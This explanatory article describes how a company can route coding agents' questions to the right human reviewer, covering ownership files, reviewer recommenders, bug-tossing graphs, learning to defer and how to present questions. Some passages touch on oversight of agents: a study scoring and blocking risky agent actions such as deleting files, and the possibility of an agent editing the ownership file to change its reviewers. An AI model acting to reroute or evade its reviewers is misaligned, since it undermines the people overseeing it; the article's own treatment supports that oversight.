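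| Files kept for | Monthly cost, paying accounts only | Monthly cost, all accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | $7 | $67 |
| 30 days | $200 | $2,000 |
| 1 year | $2,400 | $24,000 |

An infrastructure engineer who sees only a request for storage at $200 a month would reasonably approve it. The product manager might later open exports to free accounts and extend the download period to a year. Neither change looks like an infrastructure decision, but together they would make the storage bill 120 times as high. Opening exports to free accounts would also raise the number of exports to about 6,700 a day, above the threshold of 5,000 that the lead engineer recorded for reconsidering the architecture.

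An agent can split a question and send the parts to different reviewers at the same time if no part's answer depends on another's. Whether to encrypt the storage doesn't depend on which customers get exports, so the agent can ask the infrastructure engineer about encryption while it asks the product manager whether free accounts should get exports. If one answer limits the choices in another, the agent can still split the question, but it has to get the limiting answer first. For example, it should find out who gets exports before it asks anyone to approve a budget.

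If the parts depend on each other in both directions, it is better to name a lead reviewer who consults the others. The lead should usually be the person whose part would be hardest to change after release. Here that is probably the product manager, because customers will notice if the download period shrinks. She asks the infrastructure engineer what each period would cost and the lawyer how long the company may keep the files, then chooses the period. Taking the lead doesn't give her the engineer's authority, so the agent still needs his approval before it creates anything in production, but he now knows the size and purpose of the storage area he is approving. Naming a lead doesn't fully resolve disagreements between two people with authority, which are a matter of accountability.

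Some evidence from before coding agents suggests that broad consultation helps with risky changes. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, analysed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to their production systems in 2019. Firms with fewer incidents drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge to understand what a change might affect. These firms also differed in other ways, such as having less old technology, so their better results can't be attributed to consultation alone.

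### How Anthropic's Claude Code team divides review

Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) describes a similar division on a software team that relies heavily on agents. Fiona Fung, the director of engineering for Claude Code, says that Claude now handles style, finds and fixes bugs, adds tests and responds to feedback on pull requests, while people handle matters that need expertise. She wants a legal colleague to judge how much legal risk to take, and domain experts for security-sensitive code and for trust boundaries, where data or commands pass between parts of a system that trust each other to different degrees. Product managers and designers supply product sense and taste.

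These correspond fairly well to the four reasons. The lawyer brings authority as well as knowledge, and the security expert can detect a plausible wrong answer. But architecture isn't on Fung's list of things that need a human reviewer. Her team has moved away from design documents towards prototypes and discussion in pull requests, which is nearly the opposite of the written path above. That may suit a young product whose plans change quickly. Fung says her team's six-month roadmap was out of date within three months. An insurer whose systems have to last 20 years would take a bigger risk by copying this approach.

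Fung also describes product managers who write code and engineers who take on design. As roles overlap, job titles become less reliable for deciding who should answer a question. A product manager who has written half the export feature may know its code well but still have no authority to create a production queue.

The account comes from the company that sells the agent, and Fung gives no figures on failures before and after the change. It is good evidence that one team can make such a division work, but weak evidence that the division makes the software safer. Fung expects that the list of things needing a person will change with the next model.

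### Routing by seniority instead

A company can also choose reviewers by rank. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had done so after a run of outages at its online shop. According to Rogelberg's Fortune article on that report, *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026), senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

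Amazon rejects this account. It told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes, that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon says on its website that the one AI-related incident happened when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It also says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

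Other reporting suggests that Amazon did tighten its reviews in some form. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day programme that required two people to review each change to about 335 important systems. A rule that covers certain systems, regardless of who or what wrote the code, is consistent with Amazon's denial of a rule about AI tools. But that denial contradicts the Financial Times report of a sign-off rule, and the published accounts don't settle which side is right.

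Of the two reported rules, the sign-off rule based on rank routes a change by who made it, while the programme for 335 systems routes it by what it could break. The incident that Amazon acknowledges shows the weakness of routing by rank, because a senior engineer from another team could have read the same outdated page and believed it. Someone who worked on the system the page described, however junior, was most likely to notice the error.

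Seniority is still useful, probably most of all for choosing among people who already belong to the right domain. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* cites a study in which reviewers' general coding experience contributed most to the usefulness of their comments, while previous work on the particular file made no significant difference. But *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) concludes that reviewers who know the code are more likely to give useful feedback, and *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018) found that experience with a file mattered, though more of it didn't always mean better comments. An experienced engineer may therefore be a good reviewer of unfamiliar code, but these results don't show that she would be a good reviewer of the free plan, and they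 don't cover authority.

### Whether specialist approval prevents failures

Every extra reviewer adds delay, possibly without any benefit. The best-known evidence for this objection comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) surveyed people who work on software and measured two kinds of approval process. One was lightweight and clearly understood. The other was formal and required a senior manager or an outside body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. The study then tested how each related to software delivery performance, which combines how fast teams deliver changes, how often those changes fail and how quickly the teams recover.

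Respondents whose organisations had the formal approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The researchers found no evidence that the process reduced the share of failed changes, which is the benefit it should bring. The data also supported one explanation of how approvals might cause failures. When approval is slow, teams save up changes and release them in large batches, which do more damage and are harder to diagnose when they go wrong. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group.

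One sentence in the report appears to contradict this. It says earlier research found heavyweight approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that heavyweight approval was associated with fewer failures. The sentence is probably a mistake, because the next paragraph says earlier research agreed with the finding of no benefit. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, is clearer. In a passage quoted by the software vendor Kosli, it reports that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and recovery and "had no correlation with change fail rate".

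This research covers changes written by people, years before agents wrote much production code. It also can't establish causation, because an organisation with fragile systems may add approvals in response to failed changes. More importantly for routing, the finding is about approval by outside boards and senior managers. Forrester's *The New Change Management* notes that the finding concerns whether approval is centralised, and doesn't show that companies should do without a change process. In Forrester's own research, effective change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board brought no measurable benefit.

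DORA's explanation for why boards fail is an argument for domain routing. DORA warns in its current guidance that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. It recommends review by colleagues, supported by automated tests, with extra scrutiny for changes that analysis marks as high risk. It still sends important business trade-offs, such as speed to market against business risk, to a higher level. An infrastructure engineer who approves a queue on the systems he runs is much closer to the change than a board that meets every two weeks. But he is outside the product manager's team, so his review may also cause some of the delay that DORA found.

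Evidence from financial firms points the same way but isn't conclusive. The FCA found that change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed in 2019, and that some boards rejected none. Major changes still caused incidents 3.8% of the time, against 1.6% for all changes. These figures don't show whether the boards prevented incidents, because major changes are more complex, a team that expects questions from a board may prepare better, and nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without one. The firms' emergency changes, which went through some of the checks faster, caused new incidents 1.5% of the time. That comparison is also doubtful, because when an emergency change went wrong, the firm might already have had an incident open for the same problem.

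Fleming's *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals* reports on a newer survey of financial firms that separates committees from other kinds of approval. Organisations with cross-departmental committees had delivery scores about 40–60% below those with long approval chains but no committee. Organisations that required one manual approval had a median score three times that of those requiring six. Where outside approval was necessary, chains that went through the team's own manager did better, perhaps because other departments answered a manager faster. Fleming suggests that several departments can approve in parallel through the deployment software. She works for Octopus Deploy, which sells such software, and the scores measure how fast teams deliver, not how often their changes fail.

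None of this research covers agents' questions, so a company has to work out for itself when a specialist is worth the wait. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, and *L* the loss if nobody notices. Let *d*ₛ and *d*ᵣ be the chances that the specialist and the requester would catch the error, and *C* the extra cost of asking the specialist, including the delay. Asking the specialist pays if

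*p* × *L* × (*d*ₛ − *d*ᵣ) > *C*

Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time, the specialist would catch 60% of its errors and the requester 10%, and the specialist's time and the delay cost $100. For a storage design that could lose $20,000 of customers' data, asking the specialist instead of the requester saves an expected 0.05 × $20,000 × (0.6 − 0.1) = $500, so the specialist is worth asking. For a mislabelled button that would cost $200 to fix, the expected saving is $5, which is less than the $100 cost.

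The formula leaves out correct proposals that the specialist wrongly refuses. It also treats *C* as fixed, but each question sent to the infrastructure engineer makes the next one wait longer. If DORA is right about batches, slow answers can also increase *L*, because more work depends on each answer by the time it arrives. A company that wants its specialists to catch the $20,000 mistakes should send questions about button labels to someone else.

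## Finding the person who can answer

The export agent's question about the production queue is an infrastructure question, so it goes to the service owner. That is a role, and the agent needs a person's name before it can send the question. Most companies already have this information, but it is spread across several records kept for other purposes, such as reviewing code or alerting someone when a system fails.

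### Ownership files

The most precise of these records is usually in the codebase itself. A code owner is a person or team on record as responsible for part of a codebase. GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017) announced a feature that requests a review from the code owners whenever a pull request changes their files. The owners go in a file named CODEOWNERS, where each line holds a pattern for file paths followed by one or more people or teams. For the company in the export example, it might look like this:

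```
# Default owners for the whole codebase
*                     @acme/engineering

# The reporting service, which also runs exports
/services/reports/    @acme/reporting

# Definitions of servers, queues and storage
/infra/               @acme/platform
/infra/storage/       @dana

# Database queries, wherever they are
*.sql                 @acme/database
```

When several patterns match the same file, the last matching line takes precedence, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. A change to `/infra/storage/exports.yaml` matches the default line, the `/infra/` line and the `/infra/storage/` line, so GitHub asks only Dana. A change to `/services/reports/export.sql` matches the default line, the reporting line and the database line, so GitHub asks only the database team, even though the reporting team maintains the service. Whoever wrote these rules may not have intended that. If they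 put both teams on one line, GitHub would ask both, but either team's approval would satisfy a requirement for an owner's approval.

Ownership files can fail without anybody noticing. If an owner leaves and their account is deleted, their line no longer assigns anyone. If a line contains a typo, GitHub skips it. Probably more often, the file is valid but out of date. For example, a team that handed over the storage system last year may still get its review requests.

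GitHub sends its review requests when somebody opens a pull request, but not for drafts. An agent with a question halfway through its work therefore has to look up the owner itself, by finding the last line in the ownership file that matches the path it intends to change. This is easy to automate, but the agent should not be free to edit the file. GitHub takes the owners from the branch that a change will go into, so an agent can't change a pull request's reviewers by editing the file in that pull request. The edit could still affect later pull requests if it were merged, so GitHub recommends naming an owner for the ownership file too.

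This method works well for infrastructure questions when a company defines its queues and storage in text files that a program uses to create them, because the agent's proposal then has a file path. It also works for architecture questions, but with some care, because a new export service has no directory yet and its path would match only the default line. The agent should instead look up the existing components the service would affect, here the reporting service and the customer database.

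Looking up a file's owner works badly for product questions. When an agent asks whether free accounts get exports, there may not be a relevant file yet. Once the code exists, the line that decides this will be in a file the reporting team owns, so the lookup will return an engineer. A company needs a separate list that names a product manager and a deputy for each product area. In a small company, ten lines in a shared document would be enough.

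### Service catalogues and on-call rotas

An agent that restarts failed jobs may have no file to change and know only the name of the service that has stopped working. It can look up that name in a service catalogue, a directory of the programs a company runs. An entry typically lists the team responsible, how to reach it, and the other services the program depends on. The team's on-call rota then shows who is on duty.

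| Record | What the agent supplies | What it gets back | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership file | Path of a file | Person or team | A later, broader pattern overrides the right one |
| Service catalogue | Name of a service | Team and dependencies | A reorganisation moves the service but nobody updates the entry |
| On-call rota | Team and time | One person | Two engineers swap shifts by private agreement |
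| List of product areas | Name of a feature | Product manager | A new feature falls outside every area |

The agent often needs two of these sources in a row. If the export queue jams at three in the morning, the agent finds the platform team in the catalogue, then the engineer on call in the rota. Questions about a permanent change go to the service owner rather than whoever is on call.

### Sorting questions with a language model

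These records need an exact input, but an agent's question usually arrives as a paragraph of text. A language model can read the paragraph and choose a queue. The closest tests come from large cloud services, which have to send incidents (unplanned failures and outages) to the right team among many, a problem similar to routing an agent's questions. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) say in *Triangle* that manual sorting and fixed rules struggle for incidents because the data comes in many forms and what each team knows keeps changing.

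Microsoft's *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System* describes a design that leaves that knowledge with the teams. Each team has its own AI agent, which accepts or rejects incoming incidents. A rejected incident goes back to the previous team, to a team indicated by the troubleshooting guide, or into a queue for an engineer. A global system coordinates the teams' agents and picks candidate teams for each incident. In January 2025, six teams were using these agents, with 90% accuracy, and one team had cut its time to mitigate incidents by 38%. Microsoft reported these results itself and probably singled out a team that did well.

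*Intelligent Triage Interpretable Incident Triage Workflow using LLM Extracted Triage* instead describes a system that follows explicit triage rules extracted by a language model, so every decision comes with a reason that the receiving team can read. *Intelligent Triage* reports more than six months of continuous use in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with accuracy about 10 percentage points higher and shorter times to mitigation. Stated reasons should be useful for agents' questions too, since a platform engineer who sees that a question reached him because it contained the word "storage" can get the rule changed.

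Simple labels may be enough to route many questions to the right person. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), 90.7% of the incidents that monitoring systems detected went to the correct team on the first attempt, while 14.3% of those that people detected needed reassigning. The study attributes this to monitors putting the name of the failing service in the ticket title. People may also detect the more unusual incidents, which would explain part of the difference. Still, an agent can identify the codebase, service and file it is working on, and a company loses nothing by having it attach those labels to every question.

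It seems wise to have the language model choose only from a fixed list of queues, such as "infrastructure: storage" or "product: exports", and then to look up the person's name in the ownership file, the catalogue or the rota. A model that picks names from memory might choose someone who has left. The list also needs a "none of these" option that sends the question to a person, or the model will have to assign questions that fit no queue to the closest one.

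### Recommending reviewers from past reviews

All of these records depend on people keeping them up to date. The alternative is to infer who knows what from their past work. Tools that recommend code reviewers do this, and Meta has tested its own in randomised trials, which is rare in this field. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports three of these trials.

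Meta's 2018 reviewer recommender chose candidates based on who had written the lines being changed. Engineers complained about its suggestions, which included people who had since moved to other projects. The replacement ranks candidates on eight features. How long a candidate had spent looking at the same author's changes in the past 90 days contributed about 34% of the model's predictive power, and how many reviews the candidate had been assigned contributed 31%. Having changed the files in question contributed only 5%. Some features overlap, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the ranking clearly depends far more on activity and working relationships than on authorship.

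That creates a bias towards people who are already busy. The model learned to predict who would do a review, and the people who do the most reviews get the most requests. Recommending them brings them more requests, which raises their scores again. The workload is uneven to begin with. In open-source projects, the top 20% of reviewers did about 80% of the reviews, according to earlier work that Rigby and colleagues cite.

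| Trial | What Meta compared | Sample | Main result | Time in review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy and speed | New recommender against the 2018 one | 82,000 code changes, spring 2022 | One of the top three suggestions took part in 73.2% of reviews, up from 59.1% | No significant change |
| Workload | New recommender with and without a penalty for busy reviewers | 28,000 authors, winter 2023 | Workload of the top suggestion fell by 18% | No significant change |
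| One named person | A team alone against a team plus one named reviewer | 12,500 authors, spring 2023 | Reviews finished sooner | 11.6% shorter |

#### Accuracy and speed

Meta randomly assigned each code change to either the old or the new recommender, and the change's author couldn't tell which. The slowest tenth of requests took at least 4.4 seconds to show suggestions with the old recommender and at least 0.3 seconds with the new one. Speed matters because an author who has already typed in a name won't wait for a list. Clicks on suggested reviewers rose by 27%, partly because 9% more changes got suggestions.

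Better suggestions didn't make reviews faster. "Accuracy" here also means only that a suggested person later commented on the change or acted on it. It doesn't measure whether that person was right, and an agent with a question needs a correct answer.

#### Workload

The workload trial tried to correct the bias towards busy people. Meta divided each candidate's score by a penalty that grows with recent work:

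adjusted score = score ÷ e^(θ × workload)

Workload was the time the candidate had spent reviewing in the past seven days, and θ (theta), which sets the strength of the penalty, was 0.1. Suppose, in invented units, that one engineer scores 0.9 with a workload of 5 and another scores 0.7 with a workload of 1. Their adjusted scores are 0.9 ÷ 1.65 = 0.55 and 0.7 ÷ 1.11 = 0.63, so the less busy engineer moves ahead. Meta adjusted the scores of only the five best candidates, so a low workload alone couldn't put anyone on the list.

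Tests on 1.2 million past reviews predicted that the workload of the top suggestion would fall by 73%, but in the live trial it fell by 18%. The drop was smaller because people submitting changes skipped suggestions they thought unsuitable and looked further down the list. They clicked on the top name for 20% of changes instead of 30%, while total clicks hardly changed. An agent might not apply that check. If it simply sends its question to whoever is first, the penalty will take full effect, even when a person would have overruled it.

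Other companies got different results from similar tools. Microsoft's tool cut review times by 14–21%, depending on the project. Ericsson evaluated its own tool on 47 changes, concluded that it saved neither time nor work, and did not introduce it.

#### One named person

Ownership files and catalogues often name only a team, and when a request goes to a whole team, each member may assume that someone else will take it. The last trial addressed this problem. Whenever a change by an author in the test group had only a team assigned to it, the system also assigned one person, chosen at random from the top three suggested reviewers. Time in review fell by 11.6%. Reviewers didn't spend significantly less time on each change, so they don't seem to have rushed. One developer worried that the people assigned would neglect their other reviews, but Meta found no significant slowdown in those.

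This is the most useful of the three results for routing agents' questions, and the easiest to copy. A company without a recommender can still name one member of the owning team for each question, and choosing at random among several suitable people also spreads the load a little. The trial measured speed but not whether the reviews were any better.

### Code that agents wrote

Authorship is an even worse guide when agents write the code. The version history then names whoever ran the agent, or the agent's own account, and neither that person nor the agent's next session may be able to explain the file. Fung, at Anthropic, says she can't remember a change made without Claude's help in the past four months, and that asking who made a change is no longer enough. Her team first works out what it needs, such as the cause of a fault, an expert to answer a customer, or the background to a decision,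 and then asks Claude. Asking Claude this way doesn't help when nobody has made the decision yet.

Recommenders such as Meta's have a related weakness, because their strongest signal is a reviewer's familiarity with the author. If an agent's changes appear under the requester's name, the recommender will tend to suggest the requester's usual reviewers, who may know nothing about production queues. If all agents share one account, it will tend to suggest whoever reviews the most agent-written code. Meta ran its trials before this was a common problem, so any estimate of how badly such a tool would do is a guess.

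A company can rely less on authorship if someone accepts responsibility for new code before it is merged. For instance, it could refuse any pull request that adds a directory without adding a line to the ownership file. It can also look up who answered the agent's questions while it was writing the code, who changed the design, and who repaired the code the last time it failed, since these people are likely to understand it. A recorded approval is weaker evidence, because people can approve code they have barely read. The lead engineer who decided to put exports inside the reporting service is probably a better person to ask about them than the product manager whose name is on every change.

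### The cost of a wrong first choice

However a company looks up the right person, some questions will go to the wrong one. Bug reports offer the longest record of what happens next. In *Improving Bug Triage with Bug Tossing Graphs*, Jeong, Kim and Zimmermann (2009) studied 445,000 reports from two large open-source projects, Eclipse (a programming environment) and Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser). Among bugs with an assigned developer and a verified outcome, 44% in Eclipse and 37% in Mozilla were "tossed", or reassigned to another developer, at least once, and each toss took 50 days on average.

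Neither figure applies directly here. Bugs in a volunteer project can go untouched for months for reasons unrelated to who is assigned to them. Some tosses are also sensible, because a fault may need several people's knowledge. Oberhuber (2009), in *Bug Tossing Graphs*, a message to the Eclipse developers' mailing list, pointed out that some of the busiest tossers had retired and might have given up all their bugs on a single day. The count also depends heavily on how a toss is defined. Bhattacharya (2012) found that at least 93% of fixed bugs in the same two projects had been tossed, while *Reducing Bug Triaging Confusion*, using later Mozilla data, reports 29,100 tossed bugs among 98,587 (about 30%). It seems safe to conclude that wrong first choices are common where people assign work by hand, and that each one adds another wait.

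If each person who receives an agent's question has a 60% chance of being the right one, the question changes hands an average of 0.67 times before it reaches the right person. At 90%, the average is 0.11. Each recipient of a product question may take two days to respond, so misrouting would delay these questions by an average of more than a day at 60% and a few hours at 90%.

Misrouted questions are also usually harder to detect than misrouted bugs. A developer who can't fix a bug has to pass it on, which reveals the routing error. But if a product manager guesses at an architectural question, the record will show it as answered at the first attempt. A low reassignment rate may therefore mean that routing works well, or that the wrong people are answering.

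#### How a tossing graph shortens the chain

Every misrouted bug leaves a record of where it should have gone. Jeong and colleagues turn these records into a graph, in which the points are developers and each arrow carries the probability that one developer's bugs end up with another. Their example uses three past bugs, each of which passed through several developers until the last one fixed it:

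- A → B → C → D
- A → C → D → E
- C → E → A → F → D

The graph links everyone on a bug's path to the person who finally fixed it. Of the three bugs that A held, D fixed two and E fixed one, so A's arrows point to D with a probability of 67% and to E with 33%. Counting individual hand-offs would give no guidance about A's next bug, because A passed one bug each to B, C and F. When A next gets a bug that belongs to someone else, the system suggests D first and then E. The system doesn't use information about how the bug reached A, on the assumption that the route seldom matters.

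To test this, Jeong and colleagues built graphs from one set of bugs and used them to route another. Chains of nine tosses in Mozilla shrank to 2.5 on average, a cut of 72%, and chains of twelve in Eclipse shrank to fewer than four. The gains come from long chains, which are rare. Only 15 of about 15,000 Eclipse bugs had passed through ten or more developers. For short chains, the graph saved little and sometimes made the route slightly longer. In 30–40% of searches it failed because it couldn't reach the person who had fixed the bug, and it couldn't help with new developers. Jeong and colleagues suggest using it only once developers have started passing a bug around.

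Combining the graph with a program that predicts a developer from a report's text also improved first choices. After each predicted developer, the combined method inserted the person who most often received that developer's bugs. The chance that a two-name list included the right person rose from 33% to 56% for Mozilla with one prediction method, but only from 44% to 45% for Eclipse.

A company could build the same graph from its agents' questions if it records everyone who receives each question and who finally answers it. Most companies won't have enough questions for that at first, because the best settings for shortening chains ignored any link with fewer than ten cases behind it. Until they do, they can get part of the benefit more easily if whoever passes a question on also corrects the record used to send it to them.

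### Choosing among several experts

Often several people could answer a question, some better than others, but the best person doesn't have time for every question. Machine-learning researchers study how to choose among them as "learning to defer", in which a program learns whether to decide a case itself or hand it to a human expert, and which expert to choose.

For a question *i* and a possible answerer *j*, where *j* = 0 stands for the agent itself, let *e*ᵢⱼ be the chance that *j* gets it wrong and *c*ᵢ the cost of a wrong answer. The expected cost of giving the question to *j* is

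*c*ᵢ × *e*ᵢⱼ

If everyone had unlimited time, the rule would be to give each question to whoever has the lowest chance of error. The cost of a mistake wouldn't affect the choice, because it is the same whoever makes the mistake. It starts to matter once time runs short. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if question *i* goes to *j* and 0 otherwise, and let *H*ⱼ be the number of questions that *j* can take. The task is then to choose the assignments that minimise

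Σᵢ Σⱼ *c*ᵢ × *e*ᵢⱼ × *x*ᵢⱼ

while every question goes to exactly one answerer and nobody gets more than *H*ⱼ.

Suppose a specialist gets 5% of questions wrong and a generalist gets 15% wrong. Three questions arrive, and a wrong answer would do 100 units of harm on the first, 20 on the second and 10 on the third. The specialist can take one question, and the generalist takes the other two.

| Specialist takes the question worth | Expected cost |
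| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.05 × 100 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.15 × 10 = 9.5 |
| 20 | 0.15 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.15 × 10 = 17.5 |
| 10 | 0.15 × 100 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 18.5 |

With the same two people doing the same amount of work, the expected loss is nearly twice as high if the specialist gets the lowest-stakes question instead of the highest-stakes one. If the specialist takes whichever question arrives first, and the order is random, the expected loss averages about 15.2.

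The specialist should take the question for which the loss from a wrong answer, multiplied by the difference between the two reviewers' error rates, is largest. This isn't always the question with the largest potential loss. If the generalist got the question worth 100 wrong only 6% of the time, the specialist would reduce the expected loss by 1 by taking it and by 2 by taking the question worth 20. The total expected loss would then be 8.5 if the specialist took the question worth 20, and 9.5 if they took the one worth 100.

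#### DeCCaF

In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) estimates them from past decisions with a system called DeCCaF. One model estimates how likely an automatic decision is to be right. Another estimates how likely each expert is to be right on each case, which allows for experts who are strong on some types of case and weak on others. Both models give more weight in training to cases where errors do more harm. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work, within each person's workload limit.

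DeCCaF needs only one expert's opinion per training case and learns about the whole team together. Earlier methods usually needed every expert's opinion on every case, which few organisations have. Experts' workload limits can also change from day to day without retraining, for example when someone is on holiday.

The researchers tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, with nine simulated fraud analysts. They tried six combinations of error costs and alert volumes, with 25 variations of each. On average, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4%. In one typical setting, where a missed fraud counts as 1, errors cost 4.0 per hundred cases with random assignment, 3.63 with a method that gives each case to the best expert who still has room, and 3.4 with DeCCaF. DeCCaF clearly beat the best-available-expert method in five of the six combinations and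 did about as well as random assignment in the sixth.

These gains are modest, and the analysts are formulas whose errors follow a pattern a model can learn. Human reviewers may be harder to predict. The system also had about 2,900 past decisions per analyst to learn from, and an architect who answers ten questions a week would take more than five years to make that many. Questions from agents also tend to arrive one at a time, and batching them would keep the agents waiting.

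Alves and colleagues point out that any such system could be unfair to the best analyst. If she gets the hardest cases, her measured accuracy will fall, and a manager who reads only the figures might conclude that she is getting worse. They propose occasionally giving everyone randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh data for the model.

#### When nobody can say which answer was right

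Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies error penalties and limits on human attention to AI agents' actions. The study uses 125 coding-agent actions, such as installing a package or deleting files, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. A program scores each action's risk and either lets it run or sends it to a single reviewer, so there is no choice among experts. The penalty is 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for stopping a safe one. Turan assumes the reviewer becomes less accurate as requests pile up, whereas DeCCaF keeps each expert's error rate fixed.

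The study's most relevant finding for choosing an expert is that its three AI reviewers disagreed about which actions were safe. They labelled the same actions under instructions to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer judged 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Overall agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. These were models playing roles, and human engineers might agree more or less. But a specialist's 5% error rate is meaningful only if somebody can establish which answers were wrong. A bank eventually discovers most frauds, but nobody may ever find out whether free accounts should have had exports. Turan makes the same distinction, saying that where outcomes can be verified, an organisation can measure people and programs against them and use whichever does better.

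The formal method is therefore more promising for some infrastructure questions than for product and architecture questions, because wrong answers to those infrastructure questions tend to show up as outages or bills. Even for those questions, a company should first remove from the list anyone who lacks the authority to decide. Otherwise, the calculation would assign the budget holder's question to an engineer with a better record.

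A rough version needs no training data. The company sorts questions into a few levels by how much harm a mistake would do, lists who may answer each kind, and reserves some of each specialist's time for the top level. If the platform engineer can take only one more question today, he reviews a proposal to change the access rules on a shared database, and a colleague on his team answers the question about naming a storage folder.

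## What the reviewer is shown, and what the agent does while it waits

An agent's proposal to change the access rules on a shared database may reach the platform engineer while he is busy with other work. The agent has read the code and run the tests, but he hasn't seen the code or the test results. If the request leaves out something he needs, he has to find it himself or guess.

### What a usable question contains

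A usable question has six parts:

- The decision, in one sentence.
- The options and what each would lead to. The agent wrote this list and may have missed the best option, so the reviewer also needs a way to give a different answer.
- Evidence the reviewer can open, such as a test result or the exact change.
- How hard the decision would be to reverse, now and later.
- The deadline, and the reason for it.
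- What the agent will do if nobody answers.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Stephanie Jarmak adds to the information shown to the reviewer an explanation of why the system can't decide for itself. This explanation also exposes routing errors. If the reason is that somebody has to approve spending $2,000 a month, an engineer with no budget knows at once to pass the question on.

A poor version of the architecture question in the export task might read:

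> Export processing introduces contention in the reporting module. I recommend extracting a dedicated service for scalability. All tests pass. OK to proceed?

The lead engineer can't see the alternative, what either choice would cost, or how long she has. The passing tests have no bearing on where the code should run. The easiest reply is "yes". A better version would be:

> Decision: Should exports run inside the existing reporting service or in a new service?
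>
> Option A, reporting service: One team maintains exports and reports together. A very large export may slow down reports.
>
> Option B, new service: Exports and reports do not compete for the same servers. The team has another program to run, and a change to how the database stores customer records may affect both services.
>
> Option C, neither yet: You can propose something else or ask for more information first.
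>
> Evidence (linked): load test with the largest expected export; list of programs that read customer records; expected volume (670 exports a day, or 6,700 if free accounts get them).
>
> Reversing it: This would take two days of work before release, or several weeks once other programs call a new service.
>
> Why the agent is asking: No decision record covers exports, and the lead engineer decides where they run.
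>
> Answer needed by: Thursday at 17:00, because release is planned for the following week.
>
> Without an answer: The agent will finish the file format, which both options need, but will not create a service. On Friday the question goes to the head of engineering.

The load test is probably more useful to her than a paragraph of reasoning, because she can use it to check whether the agent is wrong. Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI output when checking it took less effort. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that the experiments had 731 participants and that explanations helped only when checking the answer was easier than working it out alone. For a change to access rules, Jarmak suggests tests that try forbidden actions under different identities. The platform engineer could then see who is still locked out of the shared database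 without having to infer it from the rules.

### Whether to show the agent's recommendation first

The better version leaves out the agent's recommendation. People tend to give too much weight to the first information they receive (anchoring), so a recommendation at the top of the question may influence how the lead engineer reads the load test below it.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order on 278 people who rated four products from Amazon. Everyone saw an AI summary and a set of customer reviews, in one order or the other. The summaries changed ratings more when they came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced their ratings more. Rating consumer products is very different from choosing an architecture,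 but the results suggest that reviewers should see the evidence before the agent's summary of it, and that they may not notice how much the summary has influenced them.

AI suggestions can sway experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one. The experts did better overall with the AI, but about 7% of the time its wrong advice led them to change a judgement they had got right alone.

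The nearest test in software is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), in which 29 professional developers reviewed small programs with planted defects, some from scratch and some starting from a review by ChatGPT. Both groups found a median of half the defects, although ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of them on average. The developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly stayed on the lines it mentioned, and they saved no significant time. The researchers suggest showing the automated review only after the person has submitted their own comments. However, when the researchers supplied a review that listed every planted defect, developers usually kept them all. Current models would probably find more of the defects, which would make their reviews a better starting point.

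#### The case for judging first, and its cost

Jarmak proposes that, for consequential decisions, the reviewer should give an independent judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. She relies mainly on an experiment with 199 people by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They found that such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice, while explanations did not. Participants rated the most effective measures worst. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so the measures may be least effective for the reviewers who most need them.

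Cognitive forcing functions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. Too much disruption can also reduce people's performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Developers may not want forcing functions either. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to see an AI review upfront, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

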